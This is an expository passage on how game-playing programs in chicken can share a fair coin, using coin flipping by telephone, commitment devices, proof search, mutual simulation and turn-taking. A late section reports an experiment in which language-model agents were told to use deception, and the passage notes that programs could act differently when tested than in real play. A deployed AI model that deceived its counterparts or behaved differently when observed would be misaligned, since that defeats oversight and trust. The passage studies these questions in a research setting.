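To prove this, let player 1's bit be 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Player 2 chooses its bit in any way it likes, without knowing player 1's, and picks 1 with probability q. The coin is 1 if player 1 has 1 and player 2 has 0, or the other way round:

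½ × (1 − q) + ½ × q = ½

The answer doesn't depend on q, so player 2 can't steer the coin. Player 1's own random bit protects it, even if it doesn't know how player 2 chose. If both bits are slightly unfair but independent, combining them gives a fairer coin. For example, two independent bits that are each 1 with probability 0.6 match with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

The proof requires the two bits to be independent. If player 2 sees player 1's bit before choosing its own, it can decide the result of the toss. If it can't see the bit but guesses it correctly 60% of the time, it can win 60% of the tosses. The players therefore have to choose at the same time, or the first to choose has to commit to a bit that stays hidden until the other has chosen.

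### Blum's coin toss by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) showed how to hide the bit. In his example, Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. They agree on a one-way function f, which is hard to reverse and gives a different output for every input.

1. Commit. Alice picks a random whole number x and sends Bob f(x).
2. Guess. Bob says whether he thinks x is even or odd.
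3. Reveal. Alice sends Bob x. Bob wins if he guessed right.
4. Check. Bob computes f(x) and compares it with the value Alice sent first.

This is a joint lottery in which Alice's bit is whether x is even or odd, and Bob's bit is his guess. Alice can't change x after hearing the guess, since no other number gives the same f(x). Bob can't do better than chance as long as f(x) reveals nothing about whether x is even.

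Blum worried that functions with this last property might be hard to find or might not exist. His full protocol relies instead on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Bob multiplies two secret 80-digit primes to get n. Alice picks a number x and sends Bob the remainder when x² is divided by n. Several numbers give the same remainder. A quantity called the Jacobi symbol, which anyone can calculate for a given number, is +1 for some of them and −1 for the others. Bob has to guess which it is for Alice's x.

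For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77 and x = 9. Alice sends 4, the remainder when x² = 81 is divided by 77. The squares of 2, 9, 68 and 75 all leave this remainder, but 9 and 68 have symbol +1, while 2 and 75 have symbol −1. Bob can't tell which kind Alice picked, however much computing power he has. To cheat, Alice would have to find a number of the other kind, and that would let her factor n. Here, 9 − 2 = 7, which is one of Bob's primes. Blum assumed that she couldn't factor n in a reasonable time if the primes had 80 digits.

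Either agent can bias the coin if it can read the other's memory. If Bob's program can read x before it guesses, it always guesses right. If Alice's program can read Bob's primes, it can find a number of the other kind that also passes the check, then reveal whichever number wins. If both can read, Alice has the advantage because she reveals after Bob has guessed.

However, programs that can read each other this thoroughly may not need hidden bits. Suppose player 2 can see that player 1's program draws a fair bit and has no way to alter it. Both players can then use that bit as the coin, without player 2 contributing anything. They still have to trust the device that generates the bit, and the program must not change after player 2 reads it.

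### Quitting after seeing the result

In Blum's protocol, Alice learns the result as soon as Bob guesses, while Bob has to wait for her to reveal x. If she has lost, she can stop answering, which gives her a second chance if they toss again. One retry raises her chance of winning to 3/4, so she averages 5.75 and Bob averages 3.25. With unlimited retries, she always wins.

More rounds of messages reduce this problem but can't remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two sides that each output a bit after r rounds, where a round is one message in each direction. Suppose their outputs agree with probability 1/2 + ε when both are honest. Then at least one side has a way of cheating that biases the other's output by at least:

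ε / (4r + 1)

If honest sides always agree, ε is 1/2 and the minimum bias is 1/(8r + 2). This is 10 percentage points for one round, 1.2 for ten and 0.12 for a hundred.

The proof uses the bit each side would output if the other fell silent. Before any messages are sent, these two default bits are independent, so they can't agree reliably unless at least one is predictable and therefore already biased. By the end they must agree with probability 1/2 + ε, so the probability of agreement must increase at some point in the protocol. A cheater can follow the protocol up to that point, check its own default bit and quit if the bit is unfavourable. Cleve lists 4r + 1 such strategies and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one strategy achieves at least that much bias.

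The bound applies when the two sides have only private random bits and messages, and an honest side must still output a bit if the other quits. The cheater doesn't have to break any encryption, so stronger encryption doesn't help. Cleve also describes a protocol in which the sides toss r coins and take the majority. Quitting changes the count by at most one, so the bias is at most of order 1/√r.

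An outside source avoids the bound, since neither player controls when it publishes. A helper that sides with neither player could also avoid it. Cleve's result for larger groups applies only when at least half the members may cheat, and he cites protocols that make the bias negligible when fewer than half do. Dodis and Rabin mention another way to avoid the bound, an idealised envelope that keeps a value hidden for a set time and then reveals it unchanged. If Alice had put x in such an envelope, she couldn't have stopped Bob from learning it.

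In chicken, a simpler fix is to make whoever quits yield. If Alice stops responding, Bob dares, so quitting leaves her no better off than losing the toss, as in the protocols that replace the mediator. Cleve's bound still holds, because Alice can bias the result by quitting whenever she has won. But this only makes her lose more often, so she has no reason to do it.

The repair requires both sides to agree on who quit. Blum saw that if Alice disliked the result, she could claim that Bob never sent his guess, and that Bob could claim he never received x. If each blames the other, both dare and crash. A lost message can cause the same crash even when both are honest. If this happens in 1% of rounds, each side loses 0.045 per round on average.

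A rule that both sides yield after an unexplained failure would prevent the crash, but a player that had lost the toss could then fake a failure and dare while the other yielded, earning 7 instead of 2. Having the receiver confirm each message doesn't solve the problem either, because the confirmation can also get lost.

Blum's solution is a judge who collects the signed messages and can force both sides to finish. The judge needs this power because a signature can prove who wrote a message but not who stopped responding. Karamuk and colleagues faced a similar dispute in audits, where a company could abandon an unfavourable random draw and blame a server that hadn't responded. Their auditors ask the servers directly instead of taking the company's word. The drawback is that a company fails the audit if a server really does fail.

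The equivalent in chicken would be a public log with a deadline. A player whose message isn't in the log by the deadline has to yield, whatever the reason. Both programs can check the log, so they no longer have to agree about which messages arrived. An honest player with a bad connection will sometimes lose a toss it would have won, but the two players won't crash into each other.

### Writing the coin into the source code

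The designers can avoid sending messages by each writing a random bit into their program before submitting it. When the programs receive each other's source code, both read the two bits and take their exclusive-or. Neither program has to generate a random bit while it runs, so reading the other's memory reveals nothing new. Neither side can profit from quitting midway, because both programs can compute the result as soon as they have each other's code.

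*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) uses the same idea in a more general form. Each player chooses a commitment device that selects that player's move in response to the other player's device. A device consists of a description of the joint lottery the player wants, a number r between 0 and 1, and a fall-back move. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to determine the outcome of the lottery. If the descriptions differ, each device plays its fall-back move.

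In chicken, the description could be "player 1 dares if the result is below 1/2, and otherwise player 2 dares", with Dare as the fall-back move. If the players choose 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the result is 0.3 and player 1 dares. As with the exclusive-or, the result is evenly distributed if either player picks its number evenly at random. The other player then can't gain by choosing a particular number. If it asks for a different lottery, it faces Dare and gets at most 2.

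Kalai and colleagues prove that if a joint lottery over outcomes gives each player at least its security level, some equilibrium of this kind produces the same payoffs. These payoffs include 4.5 each in Game B, which Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover, and 6 each in Game A. They use infinitely many possible numbers, but they show that a finite set is enough when the lottery's probabilities are multiples of 1/n. For a fair coin, each side needs only one bit.

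The theorem doesn't determine which lottery the players will choose. In chicken, if two players each insist on a coin weighted in their own favour, they submit different descriptions and both dare. Kalai and colleagues think it fairly likely that players will settle on the same contract if they can talk first, but find this hard to imagine if they can't.

Their devices also can't react to the other player's number, whereas an ordinary program can. It could read the other program's bit and set its own to whatever makes it win, even if the other bit was chosen at random. To prevent this, each program can be written to follow the coin only if the other's text is identical to its own except for a single digit in an agreed place. The opponent then has to write down a fixed bit in advance.

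One bit per program also gives only one toss, so if the programs play 1,000 rounds, the same side yields every time. Each designer can instead write 1,000 bits into their program, which gives a new toss for every round, but both programs can then compute all the results from the start.

All of this requires the designers to submit their programs without seeing each other's and to leave them unchanged afterwards. A designer who can edit their program after reading the other's bit can win by changing one digit. *Conditional Recall*, a 2025 paper, lists the possibility of modifying code after inspection as one of the difficulties for this kind of commitment.

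Kalai and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes for a similar contract, in which two players want the same indivisible item. Each player submits the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, player 1 gets the item, and otherwise player 2 does. A player who chooses at random gets an even chance whatever the other submits. Cryptography can replace the envelopes. For example, a player can publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes and reveal the factors later. But this again lets a player quit before revealing.

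### Taking the coin from a hash of both programs

Deriving the coin from the entire text of both programs may seem safer. The programs could join the two texts in a fixed order, hash the result and use the first bit of the hash. Changing a single character gives an unpredictable new hash, so neither designer can choose the bit directly.

This fails if one side submits second and can see the first program. The second designer can add a comment to their own program, compute the hash and see who wins. If they lose, they can change the comment and try again. Each variant wins with probability 1/2, so they need two on average, and the chance that at least one of ten wins is 99.9%. With ten tries, their side's average payoff is almost 7, and the other side's is little more than 2. The comments don't affect how the program plays, so comparing the two programs' behaviour would not expose the trick.

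Submitting at the same time isn't always enough either. If player 1 is likely to use a well-known standard program, player 2 can guess its text and search beforehand for a variant of its own program that wins the coin toss. A random number in player 1's program prevents this, because player 2 can't compute the hash without knowing that number. Each player's protection therefore again comes from its own random contribution, and the hash adds little to the simpler exclusive-or.

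A beacon value that appears after both submissions would also make the search useless, provided each side can submit only one program. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect of allowing more than one submission in their audits, where the sample depends on both a beacon value and a hash of the company's data. A company with 10 bad items among 1,000 escapes detection 35% of the time when auditors examine a tenth of the data. If it can secretly register five versions and show only the best, it escapes 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having servers accept only one version under each agreed name. In chicken, the programs can use the beacon's bit without the hash, so every version of a program gets the same toss.

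## Checking that the other program obeys the coin

Suppose both programs read the same fair coin and agree on which of them dares on heads and which on tails. The simplest program to submit is a coin-following program, which obeys the coin whatever the other program is. Two such programs form a program equilibrium in both games, for the same reason that two drivers obey a traffic light. But against an opponent that always dares, a coin-following program crashes half the time and gets 2 otherwise, so it averages 1, which is below its security level.

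A program that can read its opponent could first check whether the opponent obeys the coin, and obey it only if the opponent does. The opponent obeys the coin if, when playing against this program, it dares on one result and yields on the other, as agreed.

### Why no check works for every program

No checker can always determine correctly from a program's code whether that program obeys the coin. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M, ignores its output and then follows the coin. The new program obeys the coin if M eventually stops, but never makes a move if M runs forever. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether M stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

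Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to other properties of what a program computes. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a particular line.

A checker can still judge some programs correctly and return no verdict on the rest. The rules of the game could also require every program to move within a time limit. A checker could then run the opponent once on heads and once on tails and look at its moves. But the opponent may be written to run the checker too, and two programs can't both run each other from start to finish, since each would then take longer than the other.

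### Comparing texts

A program can avoid the problem by comparing the other program's text with its own, which doesn't require working out what the code does. A version of Tennenholtz's program adapted to the coin follows the coin if the two texts are identical and dares otherwise.

This check never accepts a program that disobeys the coin, but because it compares text, it also rejects programs that obey the coin but are written differently. Against such a program, the checker dares every time and the opponent dares half the time, so they crash half the time. The checker averages 3.5 and the opponent averages 1.

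In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) name this brittleness and Rice's theorem as the main practical obstacles to program equilibrium. Programmers who can agree on an exact program text beforehand avoid both.

### Searching for a proof

A program could instead look for a proof that its opponent will do its part. Duclaux and colleagues study such programs for the prisoner's dilemma, building on work by Critch and colleagues. Their main example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. The formal system used for the proofs is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

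Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other when k is large enough. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and that depends on what the other can prove. Critch and colleagues proved it using Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both copies cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this itself, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, it can prove P, and a large enough k lets both copies find the proof.

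These programs never refer to payoffs, so the result also holds in chicken, with Yield replacing cooperate and Dare replacing defect. Both copies yield, which gives them 6 each in Game A but only 3 each in Game B. A better program for Game B would search for a proof that its opponent follows the coin. It would follow the coin if it found one and dare otherwise. The argument from Löb's theorem should work for this program too, with P as the statement that both copies follow the coin.

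What a program does when it finds no proof can decide who yields. CupodBot is the mirror image of DupocBot, and cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when the two meet. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in their formal system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever k is:

- Swapping the names of the two moves throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
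- The two programs' searches are mirror images, so both succeed or both fail, and the programs make opposite moves.
- DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects.

In chicken, the program that yields only after finding proof would therefore get 7 every time against the program that dares only after finding proof, which would get 2.

A proof search can also reject programs that behave well, because some true statements have no short proof. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be of a false statement, which is impossible in a sound system. So it finds no proof and defects, which makes the statement true even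 though it has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

The same difficulty arises when a program cooperates only because its own search found nothing. One of their example programs defects if it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot, and cooperates otherwise. It cooperates with DupocBot, but to verify this, DupocBot would have to prove that the other program's search fails. Whether it can do so within k symbols is tied to an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs. An honest program that obeys the coin for a similar reason might fail the check, and would then average a payoff of 1 against a checker that dares.

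Duclaux and colleagues verified their results in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The core checks their work, so readers have to trust only the definitions and the core. The theorems describe what the programs would do, but running the programs would mean searching through all proofs up to a given length, which is possible in principle but impractical. Cooper and colleagues add that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about its output.

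### Simulating the other program

A program can also check its opponent by running it. If both programs do this, neither finishes, because each starts a copy of the other, which starts another copy, and so on. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution for the prisoner's dilemma in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. Each simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. But a program of this kind has access to only one earlier move. The method also doesn't extend well to three players, because each simulation may start two more and the process may never end.

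Cooper and colleagues get round both limits by letting each program control the random numbers that its simulations receive. Every program receives the other programs' code, a shared sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and a private random sequence. It also has a policy, which is a rule for choosing a move in response to a history of earlier moves. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Count the draws in the shared sequence before the first one below ε. This number is the program's time step, T.
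2. If T is 0, apply the policy to an empty history and move.
3. Otherwise, run all the programs, including itself, on shortened copies of the sequence. Removing the first T draws puts them at step 0, removing T − 1 puts them at step 1, and so on up to step T − 1.
4. Put the simulated moves in order, apply the policy to this history and move.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two draws come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 2. The program first runs both players' programs on the sequence that starts at 0.04, where they are at step 0. It then runs them on the sequence that starts at 0.35, where they are at step 1 and respond to the moves from step 0. Its real move responds to both simulated rounds.

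A single move thus imitates the last round of a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. Nothing in a program's input shows whether it is making the real move or running in a simulation, because a shortened random sequence looks like any other. Suppose a program dares out of turn at step 5. Its opponent has no warning if the real move comes at that step, but if the real move comes later, the opponent sees the dare in its simulations and can respond.

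Every simulation runs at an earlier step than the program that started it, and a program at step 0 starts no simulations. The programs therefore halt as soon as the sequence contains a draw below ε, which happens with probability 1. They halt even if the players choose different values of ε. An opponent of a different design can also simulate these programs without looping forever if it meets certain conditions, such as never calling itself and never removing more than a fixed number of draws.

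A program that halts with probability 1 can still take too long to run. If two programs of this type are at step 10 and repeat every simulation from scratch, each real move takes 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 simulations. This number grows so fast with the step that for small ε the expected running time is infinite. But only 20 of the simulations are different, one for each program at each of the ten earlier steps. With memoization, which stores each result and reuses it, the expected running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the policies themselves run quickly. When ε is 0.1, the average step is 9, so a move takes 18 simulations on average.

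### Hiding moves that use private randomness

A simulated program may also read its private random numbers, in which case the simulating program records a marker in the history instead of a move. Ideally the marker would appear only if the private numbers affected the move, but Rice's theorem rules out a general test for that. Cooper and colleagues instead test whether the program read the part of memory that holds the numbers. A program therefore gets the marker even if it reads the numbers and ignores them, but not if it only passes them on to another simulation.

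Recording the marker instead of the moves lets all the programs reconstruct the same history. The moves would have been misleading, because a program that simulates both sides would supply the private numbers for both, so the simulated moves would be correlated in a way that the real ones are not.

A policy can also punish a program for showing the marker, which appears at every step where the program consults its private draw. The punishment can apply even if the program happened to obey the coin each time. Otherwise a player could submit a program that uses a private draw to dare out of turn one time in ten, and its opponent would have trouble telling what it was doing.

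### What simulation achieves with a shared sequence

This design underlies the earlier theorem that, for small enough ε, simulating programs can sustain any joint-lottery payoffs that give each player strictly more than its security level.

The proof first shows that when all players but one submit programs of this type with the same ε, everyone's expected payoff is the same as in the last round of a matching repeated game. A player who submits some other program therefore does no better than it could with some strategy in that repeated game. The proof then has the players of the repeated game follow a fixed sequence of joint moves that gives the desired payoffs on average. If one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to its security level from then on. A small ε makes the game long enough on average for this punishment to outweigh a single round's gain.

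In Game A, the programs can support mutual yielding if each yields until it sees the other dare or show the marker, and then dares. Suppose one player's program dares at some step. If the real move comes at that step, which has probability ε once the sequence gets that far, the player gets 7 instead of 6. If it comes later, the player gets at most 2 instead of 6. The player doesn't gain on average by daring as long as ε is at most 4(1 − ε), which is true for any ε up to 0.8.

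For Game B, the programs can use the shared sequence as a fair coin. With ε at 0.1, a draw is below ε exactly when its first decimal digit is 0. The second decimal digit can serve as the coin, with even for heads and odd for tails, since it is independent of the first. Player 1 dares on heads and player 2 on tails. Each program then uses the following policy:

- If neither player has dared out of turn or shown the marker, follow the coin.
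- If the other player was the first to do so, dare.
- If this program was the first to do so, yield.

In the earlier example, step 0 uses the draw 0.04, which is heads, so player 1 dares and player 2 yields. Step 1 uses 0.35, which is tails, so they swap roles. The real move uses 0.62, which is heads, so player 1 dares and gets 7. If player 1's program had also dared at step 1, player 2's program would dare at the real move even though the coin is heads.

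Two programs with this policy never crash and average 4.5 each. A program that dares out of turn gets 0 instead of 2 if that move is the real one, and averages at most 2 instead of 4.5 if the real move comes later. Disobeying therefore never raises a program's average payoff, whatever ε is.

The fair coin would be stable even without the threat of punishment. In Game B, the threat mainly reduces what an always-dare program can earn, from 3.5 against a coin-following program to 0.64. Those crashes also lower the punishing program's payoff.

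Cooper and colleagues think a shared-coin policy like this one is workable, but they don't prove it in general. In their proof, the shared sequence still acts as a coin because it determines which step the real move comes from. If player 1 dared at even steps and player 2 at odd ones, the coin would be slightly biased. With ε at 0.1, the real step is even 52.6% of the time, so a fair scheme would need a different pattern.

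### Without a shared sequence

Cooper and colleagues also study programs that each receive only their own random sequence. These programs count steps and run simulations in the same way, but their steps and moves are independent, so they can reach only payoffs that independent choices could produce.

In Game B, this lowers the best equal payoff from 4.5 to 3.375, so the shared sequence adds 1.125 to each player's payoff. Players get 3.375 when each dares with probability 1/4. That payoff lies on the boundary of the conditions that Cooper and colleagues give, but the programs can get arbitrarily close to it by daring slightly more often. Each program can dare at a fixed pattern of steps, and its move is still random to the opponent, which doesn't know which step the program is at.

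Simulation is also a weaker check without a shared sequence. A program can base its decision on a random number that comes after the first draw below ε. The opponent's simulations all use the same value for that number, so the program disobeys in all of them or in none. If it disobeys with probability q, the opponent detects this with probability at most q. Since the two programs use different sequences, the opponent may also miss disobedience in actual play or punish a program that obeys.

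Mutual yielding in Game A survives this. Suppose a player's program dares with probability q, and the opponent independently sees this and dares with a probability close to q. The player then averages about:

6(1 − q)² + 7q(1 − q) + 2q(1 − q) = 6 − 3q − 3q²

This is below 6 for any positive q. Two programs that simulate each other can therefore earn 6 each in Game A without a coin.

In some games, a program needs to simulate the other program twice to deter it from cheating. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. If player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money only if the simulation returns the $4, a program that keeps everything 10% of the time earns player 2 an average of $2.16, more than the $2 from always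 returning the $4. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to return the $4, the average falls to $1.94, which is less than player 2 would earn by always returning the $4.

More simulations don't always help. In another example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If any defect, the first two defectors in a fixed order take 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. Pirates can also hire a lawyer, and if two of them do, all three get 9. The simulating programs can sustain full cooperation only with a shared sequence. Without one, a pirate whose program defects three quarters of the time averages more than 10 however the others respond. Cooper and colleagues prove that no other programs that rely only on simulation can sustain full cooperation without a shared sequence either, provided they don't punish opponents by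 running forever. Programs that compare text can, so a check that tolerates differences in wording sometimes achieves less than one that doesn't.

### Assumptions behind the simulations

The theorem for a shared sequence assumes that the programs already have one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each designer could write a random string of bits into their program. The programs would combine the strings with exclusive-or, as with the single bits discussed earlier, and use the result to generate a long sequence. But a finite string can produce only finitely many sequences, so there is a largest possible time step. A program at that step could infer that it was making the real move and disobey without risk of punishment. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical to exploit, and they note that the possible gain shrinks towards zero, but they leave the details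 to future work. The problem doesn't affect the fair coin in Game B, since daring out of turn causes a crash even at the last step. In Game A, a program could gain 1 at the last step by daring when both programs are supposed to yield.

The theorem also assumes that all players use the same ε. Halting doesn't require this, but programs with different values could read the coin differently. In the general construction, each program rescales the current draw using its own ε to get a number between 0 and 1. If both programs treat the lower half of that range as heads, but one uses 0.1 for ε and the other 0.2, they disagree on a fifth of all draws. Using a fixed decimal digit as the coin avoids this.

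More seriously, all three checks examine the code that a player submits, so they reveal nothing if the player runs something else. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about this in their model of partial transparency, where each program receives only a belief about its opponent. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that makes any move the player likes, without changing what the opponent observes. Then, if the players don't randomise over programs, the programs can reach only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

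In chicken, those equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one player yields. So a player who could secretly swap programs would destroy mutual yielding in Game A by daring against an opponent that expects it to yield. The model has no shared coin, but a fair coin should survive such swaps because it always selects one of these two equilibria, and a player who secretly swapped in a program that dared out of turn would cause a crash.

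Testing a program before play raises the same issue. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if the opponent sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program can behave differently on all others. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish tests from real play. In Cooper and colleagues' design, a program can't distinguish simulations from real play, but the design can't ensure that the program a player submitted is the one that actually plays.

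### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Language models can also check code, though less exactly, by reading it much as a person would. In the test described earlier, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether a strategy would always cooperate with a cooperator. When they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, the accuracy of the best model, o4-mini, fell only from about 88% to 84%, so it wasn't relying mainly on names that gave the strategy away. Asking models to reason step by step helped a lot. For example, it raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40% to 80%.

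A 12% error rate would noticeably lower payoffs in Game B. If a checker wrongly rejected 12% of coin-following programs and dared against those, it would average 4.38 against all coin-following programs, and they would average 4.08, instead of 4.5 each. This is only an illustration, since the test involved a different game and counted both kinds of error. The test also used 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

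Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write the programs. Two agents each submitted a program that could read the other's current code, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. The agents then saw each other's programs and the results, and wrote new ones. Each pairing had ten runs of ten such cycles. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and taking the other player's coins hurts that player. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

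The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less after that. The agents had largely replaced checks inside the program with rewriting between cycles. Another language model judged only 9.9% of the programs written from the second cycle on to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Players who submit a program only once can't rewrite it in response to their opponent, so they have to build any check into the program.

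Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to model a population in which more successful types of agent become more common. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. Neither game is chicken, and the programs had no shared coin to follow, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models would write programs that obey one.

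Lin and colleagues similarly use a language model as an approximate interpreter of the opponent's code. The model reads the opponent's program, writes a best response, and improves it using the payoffs and the results of software tests. They report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together on a grid, all settings where the players mostly want the same outcome. In chicken, a model that only writes best responses would yield to an always-dare program, just as the best-responding reader described earlier would.

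## Taking turns in repeated play

Players who meet many times can take turns instead of tossing a new coin for every round. In chicken, one player dares while the other yields, and they swap roles after every round. In 1957 Luce and Raiffa predicted that people playing battle of the sexes repeatedly without talking would take turns "after some preliminary jockeying" (quoted in Lau and Mui, *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, 2005).

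### When alternation is worth it

Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry in infinitely repeated 2 × 2 games*, study alternation in a whole family of games that includes chicken. Let h be the payoff of a lone darer, l the payoff of a lone yielder, s the payoff to each player if both yield, and t the payoff to each in a crash. Alternation beats mutual yielding if

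h + l > 2s

Alternation must also beat a crash, which it always does in chicken. With payoffs of 7 and 2, it beats mutual yielding whenever mutual yielding gives each player less than 4.5. This condition holds in Game B, where 7 + 2 = 9 and 2s = 6, but fails in Game A, where 2s = 12.

In Game A the players should therefore try to yield together in every round, which takes some patience. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that there is a next round. As with the simulating programs, a player who dares when both should yield gains 1 now and loses 4 in every later round if the other then dares forever, so daring isn't worthwhile if δ is at least 0.2. Alternation is mainly useful in games like Game B, because in Game A even players with a lower δ get 4.67 per round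 from independent randomising and only 4.5 from alternation.

### The advantage of going first

Alternation treats the players equally except that one of them has to yield first. Let V_H be the total discounted payoff of the player whose turn it is to dare, and V_L that of the other player. After each round they swap places, so

V_H = h + δV_L

V_L = l + δV_H

Substituting each equation into the other gives V_H = (h + δl)/(1 − δ²) and V_L = (l + δh)/(1 − δ²). In Game B with δ = 0.9, V_H is 46.32 and V_L is 43.68. Multiplying each total by 1 − δ gives a per-round average, which is the constant payoff per round that would be worth the same. The average is (h + δl)/(1 + δ) = 4.63 for the player who dares first and (l + δh)/(1 + δ) = 4.37 for the other.

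The difference between them is (h − l)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which grows as δ falls.

| δ in Game B | Dares first | Yields first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 4.63 | 4.37 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 5.33 | 3.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 6.55 | 2.45 | 4.09 |

For very impatient players, a rota is almost the same as a single round of chicken, in which one gets 7 and the other gets 2.

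One fair coin toss before the first round removes the advantage in expectation. Each player then expects 4.5 whatever δ is, although the winner of the toss still ends up slightly ahead.

Longer turns make the order matter more. If each player dares for ten rounds in a row and δ is 0.9, the first player averages 5.71 and the second 3.29. In their paper on battle of the sexes, Lau and Mui show that when players have to settle the order by themselves, one-round turns give both players the highest payoffs.

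### Why alternation needs no patience in chicken

Suppose the rota depends only on the round number, so that player 1 dares in odd rounds and player 2 in even rounds, whatever has happened before. A player who breaks the rota once then changes only that round's payoffs. It can't gain by this, however little it cares about the future, because both scheduled outcomes are Nash equilibria of the single round. Bhaskar points out that players in such games can ignore deviations and carry on. But if one player keeps refusing to yield, the other may give up and yield even on its own turns to dare.

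Alternation also survives a known last round in chicken. Whoever has to yield in that round still prefers 2 to a crash.

Games in which daring is better whatever the other player does are less forgiving. Lau and Mui give the example of an unusual prisoner's dilemma in which a lone darer gets 6, a lone yielder −1, both get 2.3 if they yield and both get 2 if they dare. Alternation pays 2.5 per round before discounting, more than the 2.3 from mutual yielding. But a player whose turn it is to yield can gain 3 at once by daring. If the players respond to this by both daring forever, yielding on schedule is worthwhile only if

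(l + δh)/(1 − δ²) > t/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ > (t − l)/(h − t), which is 3/4 in the example. With δ = 0.7, the player whose turn it is to yield would dare. Alternation would also fail here if the players knew which round was last. Nobody would yield in that round, so nobody would have a reason to yield in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

Ward (1998) had already studied when players keep taking turns in repeated chicken and in this kind of prisoner's dilemma. He was interested in politicians who share power this way. According to Lau and Mui, he did not analyse how the players start taking turns or who goes first.

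### Starting a rota without an agreement

Lau and Mui supply that missing part for players who can't talk and have no shared coin. Their strategy has four rules:

1. In the first round, each player independently dares with probability p.
2. If both make the same move, they try again with the same p.
3. Once their moves differ, they alternate. Each plays the move that the other played in the previous round.
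4. If anyone breaks the rota, both go back to the first rule.

The probability p has to make each player indifferent between the two moves, as in a single round of chicken. Let V be the total discounted payoff that each player expects while they are still randomising. Then V has to equal both of the following:

- Dare: p(t + δV) + (1 − p)V_H
- Yield: pV_L + (1 − p)(s + δV)

If both dare, they crash and start again. If only one dares, the rota begins, and that player has had its first good turn. If both yield, each gets s and they start again.

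In Game B with δ = 0.9, the two expressions become 0.9pV + 46.32(1 − p) and 43.68p + (1 − p)(3 + 0.9V). Eliminating V leaves the equation

9.63p² + 1.77p − 3.1 = 0

Its positive solution is p = 0.483. This gives V = 42.36, an average of 4.24 per round, compared with 4.5 when the players take turns in an order decided by a fair coin. Lau and Mui prove that, for any δ, exactly one such p exists in every game of this family where a player who yields alone gets more than it would in a crash.

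In a single round of Game B, each player would dare with probability 2/3. Here they dare less often because losing the first round lowers a player's total payoff by only 2.64 (V_H − V_L), compared with 5 in a single-round game. The chance of a crash in each opening round falls from 44% to 23%. The players' moves differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so one player dares alone after an average of 1/(2p(1 − p)) rounds, or about two.

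The opening contest reduces each player's payoff only once. At δ = 0.9 it lowers each player's expected total of 45 by 2.64, and at δ = 0.99 the average payoff is already 4.47. *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2003) proves that the average approaches (h + l)/2 as δ approaches 1.

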